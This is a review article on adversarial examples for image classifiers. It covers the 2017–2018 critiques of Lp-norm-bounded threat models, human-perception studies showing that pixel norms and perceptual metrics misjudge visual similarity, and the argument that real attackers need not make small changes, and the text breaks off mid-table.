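# Critiques of norm-bounded threat models and the push for unrestricted adversarial examples, 2017–2018

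## The norm-bounded attacker and why researchers adopted it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Most early research on adversarial examples concerned image recognition, and most of it assumed that the attacker could only make small changes to the pixel values of an ordinary image, with the size of the change measured by a mathematical norm. This assumption is part of a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In 2017 and 2018 several research groups objected that the assumption matches neither human eyesight nor the behaviour of real attackers. They proposed wider classes of attack, including rotated images, visible stickers and pictures generated from scratch.

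### Image classifiers and the finding of 2013

An image classifier takes an image encoded as numbers and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "ship". The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses images with known labels. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and moves the parameters the opposite way. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that this method was reaching human-level scores on several benchmarks by about 2013. Before then, he writes, networks made so many mistakes that few people were interested in the ones an attacker could cause.

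An attacker can use the same mathematics with the roles exchanged, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the results. Given an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces the wrong label:

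$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

They could solve this only approximately, but the approximation worked on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. With AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs, they altered randomly chosen pictures until the network labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

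Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The altered digits also caused errors in other models, which researchers call transfer. The error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on which model the attack was made for and which model it was tested on.

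Szegedy and colleagues spelled out the assumption that made this surprising: a tiny change to an image does not normally change what it shows, so a classifier that performs well on a photograph should also perform well on images very close to it. Biggio and colleagues had independently published gradient-based attacks earlier the same year.

### Two definitions

The term has since carried two meanings. In the narrow one, an adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of an input that the model handles correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, speak of data "modified very slightly" in order to cause a misclassification. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the formal version. For a classifier F, an original x of class c, a distance D and a threshold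 ε, an input x̂ is an adversarial example if

$$F(x)=c \;\wedge\; F(\hat{x})\neq c \;\wedge\; D(x,\hat{x})\leq\varepsilon$$

In the broad sense, an adversarial example need not be derived from an original input or stay close to one. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines the term as covering any input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted this wording in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it emphasizes the adversary who supplied the input and doesn't require the input itself to have any special property.

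Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, also prefers the broad definition. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a confusing setting, even though he altered no pixels. He also points out that the broad definition requires only an attempt to cause an error. If the definition required the attempt to succeed, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare defences.

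The narrow definition, with a norm as the distance, excludes the apple and most of the attacks that the critics of 2017 and 2018 had in mind.

### Measuring a change with Lp norms

For a change δ to an input of d numbers, the Lp norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The adversarial-example literature uses three members of the Lp family. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length. L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single value. L0 is the number of values that change. The formula does not cover p = 0, and L0 is not a true norm, although it is called one.

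The three norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Take a 32×32 colour image, the format of the widely used CIFAR10 dataset. It has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in total, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one attacker shifts every value by 8/255, and another turns a 5×5 black square white.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
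| A 5×5 black square turns white | 75 | 8.66 | 1 |

The L2 figure for the uniform shift is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072. The square covers 25 pixels, or 75 values, and each value changes by 1, so its L2 figure is the square root of 75. The largest possible values for an image of this format are 3,072, 55.43 and 1.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input. An L∞ ball with ε = 8/255 contains the shifted image and excludes the one with the white square. An L0 ball with a budget of 100 values does the reverse. So the choice of norm determines the kind of change the attacker may make.

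L∞ became the usual choice after Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They began with the precision of digital images. An image stored with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change in which every element is smaller than that. They then explained why classifiers respond anyway. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The L∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the output grows with n, which is very large for images.

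Neural networks, they argued, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method makes a single step,

$$\hat{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 it gave an error rate of 89.4% in one type of neural network, which assigned its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%.

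### The standard rules

By mid-2018 a large literature on defences had grown up around this kind of attack, often without a statement of the game being played. Gilmer and colleagues inferred the rules from the way in which papers tested their defences, and found that one set fitted well over fifty of them. The attacker receives a starting point, an image drawn at random from the data. The attacker may add any perturbation whose norm is at most ε, and looks for the one that raises the loss most:

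$$\delta_{adv}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\leq\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

The score is an average over the data distribution p(x, y):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p(x,y)}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x+\delta_{adv})\neq y\big)\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the classifier errs and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Papers often call this quantity "adversarial robustness", which is confusing because a lower value means a more robust model. Many instead report the complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack. Both figures depend on the algorithm that searches for the perturbation. Finding the true maximum is computationally intractable in general, and a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is.

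A full threat model also specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attacker wants any error, while a targeted attacker needs a particular wrong label, for example to pass a face-recognition gate as a specific employee. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals, but papers differ on whether the attacker may query the model and see its outputs, and Goodfellow complains that authors use the term "black-box" inconsistently.

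Hiding a model's internals offers limited protection. An attacker can send chosen inputs to the target model, train a substitute on the labels it returns, and compute adversarial examples for the substitute. OpenAI explains that the target very often misclassifies these examples too.

The order of play also matters. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and usually wins. Gilmer and colleagues read the standard rules as making the defender commit first and leaving the attacker free to adapt.

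Some early work departed from these rules. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported in 2015 that networks assign confident labels to images no person can recognise. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, cite this finding as a reason not to rely on a model's confidence scores. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, searched for the smallest geometric transformation that changes a classifier's label and found that standard networks fail under slight combinations of shifting, rotating and scaling.

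### Adversarial training

The main defence under the standard rules is adversarial training, in which the model is attacked during training and trained to label the attacked inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with their one-step method, giving clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. The error rate on MNIST digits attacked with the same method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but attackers who used more computation could still break the model.

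Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the form that later work took over:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the data distribution and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the attack from the standard rules. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the worst input the attacker can find near each image.

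They used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. PGD starts at a random point inside the ball and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back to the nearest place inside, which for an L∞ ball means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value. It repeats this several times, and the network then takes a normal training step on the resulting image.

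The method depends on the quality of the inner search, since a model trained against weak attacks learns to resist only weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence for the images they examined, but it cannot rule out a rare point with much higher loss that gradient-based searches miss.

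On CIFAR10 they allowed a change of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, the same 8/255 as in the example above. Ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. Under a black-box transfer attack, which used PGD images computed on a separately trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2%. They called the CIFAR10 result "still far from satisfactory". Results on MNIST were much better. With ε = 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

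In the formula, 𝒮 can be any set of changes that can be searched for bad cases; it need not be a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues used the L∞ ball because recent work had treated it as a natural choice, and they called richer notions of visual similarity an important direction for later research.

### What made the ball attractive

To score an attack, an evaluator needs the correct label for the altered image. The dataset labels only the original image, and asking people to label every altered one is slow and expensive. The norm ball removes the need for this. If ε is small enough that no change within the ball alters what the image shows, the original label holds everywhere in the ball. A computer can then generate and score thousands of attacks, even during training. Goodfellow and colleagues had the idea in 2014, when they described adversarial training as learning with a "heuristic labeler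 that copies labels from nearby points". Brown and colleagues designed a contest without a norm ball, so human judges must look at each submitted image to establish its class.

By this reasoning, ε should be as large as possible without changing the input's true class, because a larger ball tests the model on more of the input space. According to Goodfellow, people often mistakenly think the goal is to keep the changes imperceptible.

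Goodfellow also used the argument to defend L∞ against L2, citing distances between MNIST digits. Under L2, a particular 4 and a particular 9 are only 2.83 apart, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a 4 legible, measures 4.8. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noise is therefore large enough to turn that 4 into a 9. Under L∞, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a threshold between those values allows the noise but not a change from one digit to another. The cap on each pixel stops the attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels to erase or draw a pen stroke. Goodfellow said that L0 and L1 do better in other examples, and that in malware detection the changes of interest are those that leave a program working.

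Goodfellow compares the norm-ball game to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient, and says that the game does not model a current security problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the game was intended in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Later experiments tested whether it did. Both accounts date from 2018 and have Goodfellow as an author, so they are partly his recollection of his own intentions. The 2014 paper partly supports them, because its argument is about what networks fail to learn and it already copies labels from original inputs to perturbed ones.

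Many researchers instead adopted the ball to represent images that look similar to people. Mądry and colleagues say they chose 𝒮 to capture perceptual similarity, and Sharif and colleagues report that most research sought changes a person would not notice, usually measured with an Lp norm. This reason rests on a claim about human vision, so evidence about human vision can refute it. The label-copying argument is harder to refute, because it fails only where a change inside the ball alters what the image shows.

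## Whether Lp distance matches what people see

Using a norm ball to represent human perception assumes that two images look alike exactly when the Lp distance between them is small. Sharif and colleagues split this assumption into two claims that experiments can test separately. Small distance is necessary for similarity if every image that looks like the original lies within the threshold ε, and sufficient if every image within the threshold looks like the original. They argue that both claims fail for the commonly used norms.

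A small Lp distance may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike to people. If it is unnecessary, an attacker who stays inside the ball overlooks attacks that would work, and a defender who trains only on the ball gets no protection against them. If it is insufficient, the ball contains images that people would label differently from the original, and adversarial training teaches the network to give those images the original's label.

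### Similar images that lie far apart

For the first claim, Sharif and colleagues measured two images from a 2017 study in which Engstrom and colleagues fooled CIFAR10 classifiers by slightly rotating and shifting pictures. One was a dog misclassified as a cat, and the other was a horse misclassified as a truck. People see the same animal in almost the same position in the original and altered pictures. Yet each altered picture had an L0 distance from its original of at least 3,010 out of a possible 3,072, an L2 distance of at least 15.83 out of 55.43, and an L∞ distance of at least 0.87 out of 1. For comparison, an image within an L∞ distance of 8/255 from its original has an L2 distance of at most 1.74.

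The distances are so large because an Lp norm compares only values at the same position in the two images. It doesn't measure whether a value has moved to a neighbouring pixel. For example, a 32×32 colour image of vertical black and white stripes can be shifted one pixel to the right, with the column that drops off the right edge reappearing on the left. Only the columns at the edges of stripes change, but each value in them changes by 1, the full range.

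| Width of each stripe | Values that change (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 3,072 | 55.43 | 1 |
| 2 pixels | 1,536 | 39.19 | 1 |
| 4 pixels | 768 | 27.71 | 1 |
| 8 pixels | 384 | 19.60 | 1 |

Shifting the narrowest stripes raises all three distances to the largest value an image of this format allows, even though the picture still shows the same stripes. The striped image is closer to a plain mid-grey square, at 27.71 in L2 and 0.5 in L∞, than to its own shifted copy. Most photographs have softer edges, so a shift changes them less, but the dog and the horse still ended up far outside any ball in normal use.

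### Different-looking images inside the ball

To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues ran one online study for each of the three norms, with 399 US participants in total. They asked separate groups to say what a picture showed, rather than how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in many ways. If the group that sees the original and the group that sees the altered copy give different answers, the two pictures are certainly not similar.

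Each participant saw only one kind of picture. One group saw unaltered originals, a second saw adversarial images that fooled a network but were not meant to mislead people, and a third saw images at a comparable distance from the originals that were meant to mislead both people and the network. Each person assigned one of ten labels to each of 25 pictures and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The target networks were the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR10 models of Mądry and colleagues, which were among the hardest to fool at the time.

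The L0 study used 75 MNIST digits. For the second group, a standard attack succeeded on 68 of them and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. For the third group, a member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's output as they worked and changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, about 35 of 784.

The other two studies each used 100 CIFAR10 images. In the L2 study, every altered image was at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from its original. The researchers started with a 2004 algorithm by Wang, Bovik and colleagues that can find images at a fixed L2 distance with either high or low scores on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. The second group's attacks started from high-scoring images and the third group's from low-scoring ones. The L∞ study used a distance of 0.1 and adjusted the image to raise or lower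 SSIM after each step of a PGD attack.

The table gives the average share of pictures that people labelled correctly.

| Norm and dataset | Originals | Made to fool the network only | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The most striking result is for L0, where the hand-edited digits differed from the originals in slightly fewer pixels than the ordinary adversarial ones did, yet people read only 3% of them as the original digit. Their average confidence in these answers was high, at 4.19. In the CIFAR10 studies, the images mainly confused people, and average confidence in the third group fell to 2.97 for L2 and 3.04 for L∞, against 4.31 and 4.45 for the originals.

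The thresholds in the CIFAR10 studies were generous. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, about three times the budget of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used on the same dataset. The L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the largest L2 distance possible within that budget. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no accepted limit in the literature. They justified it by the second group's accuracy, which was not significantly lower than accuracy on the original images.

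Sharif and colleagues cautioned that published adversarial examples may well be imperceptible, since the algorithms that make them are not designed to search for the images in the ball that mislead people. The studies show that the threshold does not exclude such images. The group also conceded that a lower threshold might make it impossible to fool people, although it might make the ordinary attacks fail too.

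### Whether a smaller ball is safe

The obvious reply is to shrink the Lp ball until no change within it can alter what the image shows. On MNIST, the usual L∞ radius of 0.3 looked safe because Goodfellow had put the distance between the closest two images of different digits at 0.76. But the image halfway between those two is only 0.38 from each, and the attacker can use any image that people read as a different digit, even if it isn't in the dataset.

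Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such images. They called them invariance-based adversarial examples: the attacker changes what the image shows, and the model fails by keeping its old answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the work and gave the definition for a norm ball. Let 𝒪 be an oracle that returns the true label, which in practice means a panel of people. For a correctly classified x, an invariance-based example x* satisfies

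$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\leq\varepsilon$$

The definition also requires that people still recognise x* as a member of some class, which rules out meaningless smudges.

The attack doesn't use the model it is meant to fool. It starts from a digit, say an 8, and searches the training digits with other labels. It rotates and shifts each one slightly to line it up with the 8, picks the closest match, and alters the 8 to resemble it. For L0, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries leaving some out, so that it changes only the strokes that matter. The successful L0 attacks changed 25.9 pixels on average.

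Tramèr and colleagues showed 40 people digits altered by their attacks, mixed with unmodified ones. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a label other than the original. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. The L∞ attack succeeded on 21% at a radius of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same L∞ limits, and succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 is therefore too large for some digits, and 0.4 is too large for most.

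Models that resist ordinary attacks did worse on these images than a model with no defence. At a radius of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits they gave a new label, while a network trained for that radius with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. These percentages rest on few images, since most attempts to change people's labels at 0.3 failed, but the undefended network also did better at 0.4 and under L0.

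This happens because adversarial training gives every point in the ball the original image's label, even where people see another digit. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. This step removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust under L∞. But an attacker can draw a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 that people can see, and this step also removes it.

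Proofs of robustness don't solve this problem, because they also assume that a small Lp change leaves the correct label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence proven to have at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automated examples at that radius, the defended model returned the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. It matched the labels that people gave to the altered images only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the examples made by hand. The proof is correct, but the 87% figure includes many answers that people would call wrong.

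A small enough radius fixes this failure of sufficiency but makes the failure of necessity worse, as Tramèr and colleagues explain. For each image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns it into something else. A ball with a radius below ε*(x) contains no such changes. But if the norm does not follow human judgement, some harmless changes fall outside the ball, and robustness inside it does not guarantee robustness to them. A larger ball covers more of the harmless changes but also takes in harmful ones. In one of their examples, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely noticeable. Any L2 ball around the photograph that includes the noise therefore also includes the pineapple.

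MNIST is an unusual dataset, with centred digits that are nearly pure black and white. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. They suspect that its uniformity helps over-robust models score well. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST but probably not in handwriting generally. When they added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained for a large radius still did worse than the undefended network.

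The standard CIFAR10 budget of 8/255 matches human perception much better, though not completely. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Attacks succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The researchers accepted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They judged 727 images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set.

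In 39% of the invalid images, the attack led most people to give the same wrong answer as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Poor original images don't fully explain this, because people were much more accurate on average on the clean versions. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team's separate projection of how robustness grows with model size and training data also levelled off near 90%. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

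Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from their own team are not enough to establish a precise human ceiling. The number of invalid images also depends on the network they attacked. They cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that adversarial images mislead people more easily when built against a robust network. This fits Sharif and colleagues' caveat that the ball can contain misleading images that an attack need not find. As defences improve, attacks have to use more of the ball, so they find such images more often.

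### People with little time to look

All of these studies take the correct label from people, and people's answers depend on how long they look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a flickering pattern to cut off further visual processing. In each session, the viewers chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

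The researchers built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because they expected one that fooled many networks to be more likely to fool another kind of visual system. They gave each network an initial layer that imitates the eye by blurring the image away from the centre of gaze. The L∞ budget was 32 on the 0–255 scale, which was large enough for people to notice the change but, in the researchers' judgement, too small to alter how an unhurried viewer would label the picture.

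Any noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so one control added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its size and texture but misaligns it with the picture. Of 35 people in the cat and dog sessions, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down controls. The pattern was similar in the other sessions, though the difference from the upside-down control was weaker for spiders and snakes.

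In another test, neither option was correct. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane with a perturbation that pushed the networks towards "dog", and have to choose between cat and dog. People in all three groups picked the attacker's target significantly more often than chance. Poor image quality cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled viewers without changing the true class, because people with no time limit generally still saw the original object. A change can therefore mislead someone who glances at a picture even if it preserves the class for someone who studies it. The study's L∞ budget was also larger than the 25.5 at which Sharif and colleagues reduced people's accuracy on CIFAR10 thumbnails to 36%. The comparison is loose because the two attacks had different aims, but it suggests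 that an L∞ number means little without the picture's size and the viewing conditions.

### When a change becomes visible

People usually notice that a picture has changed long before they would give it a different label. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether pixel norms match what people notice, for an attacker whose images must get past a human inspector. In a survey of 32 attack papers, they found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of those did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

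They framed the assumption generously. It holds if there is some p such that every image x₀ has a threshold r(x₀), below which people cannot see a change and above which they can:

$$\text{the change is visible}\iff\|x-x_0\|_p\geq r(x_0)$$

For Lp distance to match what people see, all barely visible changes to a given image must have the same Lp size. This threshold may differ from one image to the next, and nobody has to know its value.

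Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step, stopping when they first noticed a difference. The changes included two standard adversarial perturbations, as well as boxes and scattered dots.

The results ruled out each of the usual norms as a measure of what people see. On the panda image, a fast gradient sign perturbation became visible at a median L1 size of 1,068,581, while coloured dots on 96 random pixels became visible at 8,928. Just-visible changes to the same image also differed several-fold in L2 and L∞ size.

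To rule out every other value of p, they used changes in which the attacker moves s values by the same amount a. The size of such a change is

$$\|x-x_0\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two changes with the same s should therefore become visible at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either at random locations or around the eyes. People noticed the scattered changes at a median step of 62 and the changes around the eyes at 37. In the panda picture, they noticed a brightness change sooner when it covered a large central square than when it covered the whole picture, although the whole-picture change is at least as large under every norm.

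No pixel norm passes these tests. Of the measures tested, L3 was the best approximation, but hardly anyone uses it and its values still varied considerably. That ranking rests on only three photographs and ten kinds of change, so it is less certain than the finding that no norm passes. Participants could also look back at the original at any time, which a real inspector often can't do.

Later evidence from modern attacks also shows that attacks with the same Lp budget can differ in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that process both images and text, includes a small comparison of four methods at the same nominal L∞ budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 attacked images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those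 from each of the two least visible methods. Because participants had to pick half the images, these figures measure only relative visibility.

### SSIM and LPIPS

If pixel norms fail, a better measure of similarity might take their place. The older of the two best-known candidates is the structural similarity index (SSIM), from the 2004 work of Wang, Bovik and colleagues. It compares two images through small windows, and within each window it multiplies three terms:

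$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ is the standard deviation, and σxy is the covariance of the two images. The constants C prevent division by values near zero. The terms compare brightness, contrast and local pattern. A score of 1 means the images are identical, and the lowest possible score is −1.

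SSIM still compares pixels at matching positions, so it also handles small shifts badly. For the one-pixel stripes and their shifted copy, brightness and contrast agree almost perfectly, but light pixels line up with dark ones, so the score is close to −1. Sharif and colleagues found that the slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against its original. SSIM can also give high scores to images that people see as different. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, the score was 0.95, while adding noise to the original photograph gave 0.87. Sen and colleagues rejected SSIM as well, because changes that were only just visible received clearly different scores in their study.

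*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang et al., 2018) introduced learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network trained to classify photographs. Zhang and colleagues collected a large set of human judgements in which people saw a reference image with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference. Distances between a network's activations predicted these choices much better than SSIM and other earlier measures did.

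To compute LPIPS, as *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains in using it to detect generated images, one feeds both images through the network and records the activations at several layers. Learned weights then make some channels count for more than others. The distance is the difference between the two sets of activations, averaged over the positions in each layer and added up over the layers:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}(y))\big\|_2^2$$

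The symbol â stands for the activations of layer l at position (h, w), scaled to unit length. H and W are the layer's height and width, and w_l stands for the learned weights. A lower value means the images are more similar.

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in the same way they would fool a classifier. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 sets of three images from the data of Zhang and colleagues on which all the human raters had agreed. They then altered the version closer to the reference until the metric ranked it as the more distant one. The alterations were too small for people to notice, so the human preference stayed the same.

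This kind of attack fooled every metric they tested, traditional or learned. Some attacks used the metric's gradients, and another changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's output. Images that they had warped to fool LPIPS also fooled other metrics. These images look unchanged but lie far from the originals in LPIPS distance, so in Sharif and colleagues' terms, a small LPIPS distance is not necessary for similarity. Sen and colleagues had seen a related effect in the last hidden layer of another network. Barely visible adversarial changes to the macaw moved the activations by a median of 13.6, while equally visible red dots moved them by 1.8.

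Ghildyal and Liu describe one repair to LPIPS, a variant called E-LPIPS that averages the distance over many randomly transformed copies of the images. They had earlier redesigned LPIPS themselves to tolerate small shifts. Tramèr and colleagues prove a more general limit. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could classify any new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the recognition task itself. The proof does not rule out a good measure of whether people can see a change, because such a measure would not have to place all dogs closer to one another than to cats.

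### Perceptual metrics in 2025 and 2026

No perceptual metric has replaced the Lp norm. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker by LPIPS distance and trained a defence on that basis. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that pixel norms are still widely used and calls their relation to human perception "not straightforward". Several recent papers still limit the attack by Lp norm but also report perceptual metrics. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists SSIM and LPIPS among the usual measures of imperceptibility and cautions that such scores do not always match human vision.

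The additional scores provide information that the budget does not. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports LPIPS and SSIM for attacks at three L∞ budgets. Average LPIPS rises from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47. The scores also vary widely within each budget. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, nearly as large as the average.

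Human ratings give little reason to trust any one of these scores. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of unrestricted attacks, compares people's ratings with metrics that measure an altered image against its original. The metric that agreed best with people, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with their ratings, and for three of the six attacks the correlation was close to zero. It gave very similar scores to the attacks that people rated best and worst.

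Some researchers respond by reporting many metrics at once. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine, on the grounds that different metrics give conflicting results on adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against each of them. This describes an attack more fully but does not set a new rule for what the attacker may do. Sharif and colleagues had already noted that combining flawed conditions does not necessarily fix them. If an image must pass every test, the combined rule rejects any harmless image that one test wrongly rejects. If an image needs to pass only one test, a single lax test can let a misleading image through.

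*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) defines its attack by an L1 budget and measures distortion separately with LPIPS and a related learned metric, DISTS. It treats a lower score as evidence of lower measured distortion, but not as evidence that people cannot see the change.

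## Whether real attackers need small changes

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that the standard rules, which limit attackers to small Lp changes, would lack a strong security motivation even if those were exactly the changes people cannot see. Their reason was that they could find no realistic attacker who has to hide the change.

Gilmer and colleagues started from the premise that research claiming to improve security should model a threat somebody could plausibly face. Such a model has to state what the attacker can submit, and the limits on the attacker should come from a real product or service. When they examined systems that people have reason to attack, they found that attackers could make obvious changes or build an input from scratch. They also found that in most of the examples defence papers gave as motivation, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.

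Gilmer and colleagues criticized only papers that give security as their reason for defending against small perturbations. They exempted work that studies such perturbations for other reasons, along with much of the older research on spam, malware and network intrusion.

### Five action spaces

The action space is the set of inputs an attacker is allowed or able to submit. Gilmer and colleagues sort action spaces by whether the attacker has to modify a given starting point and by what the finished input must look like or do.

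| Action space | Starting point | What the attacker may submit |
|---|---|---|
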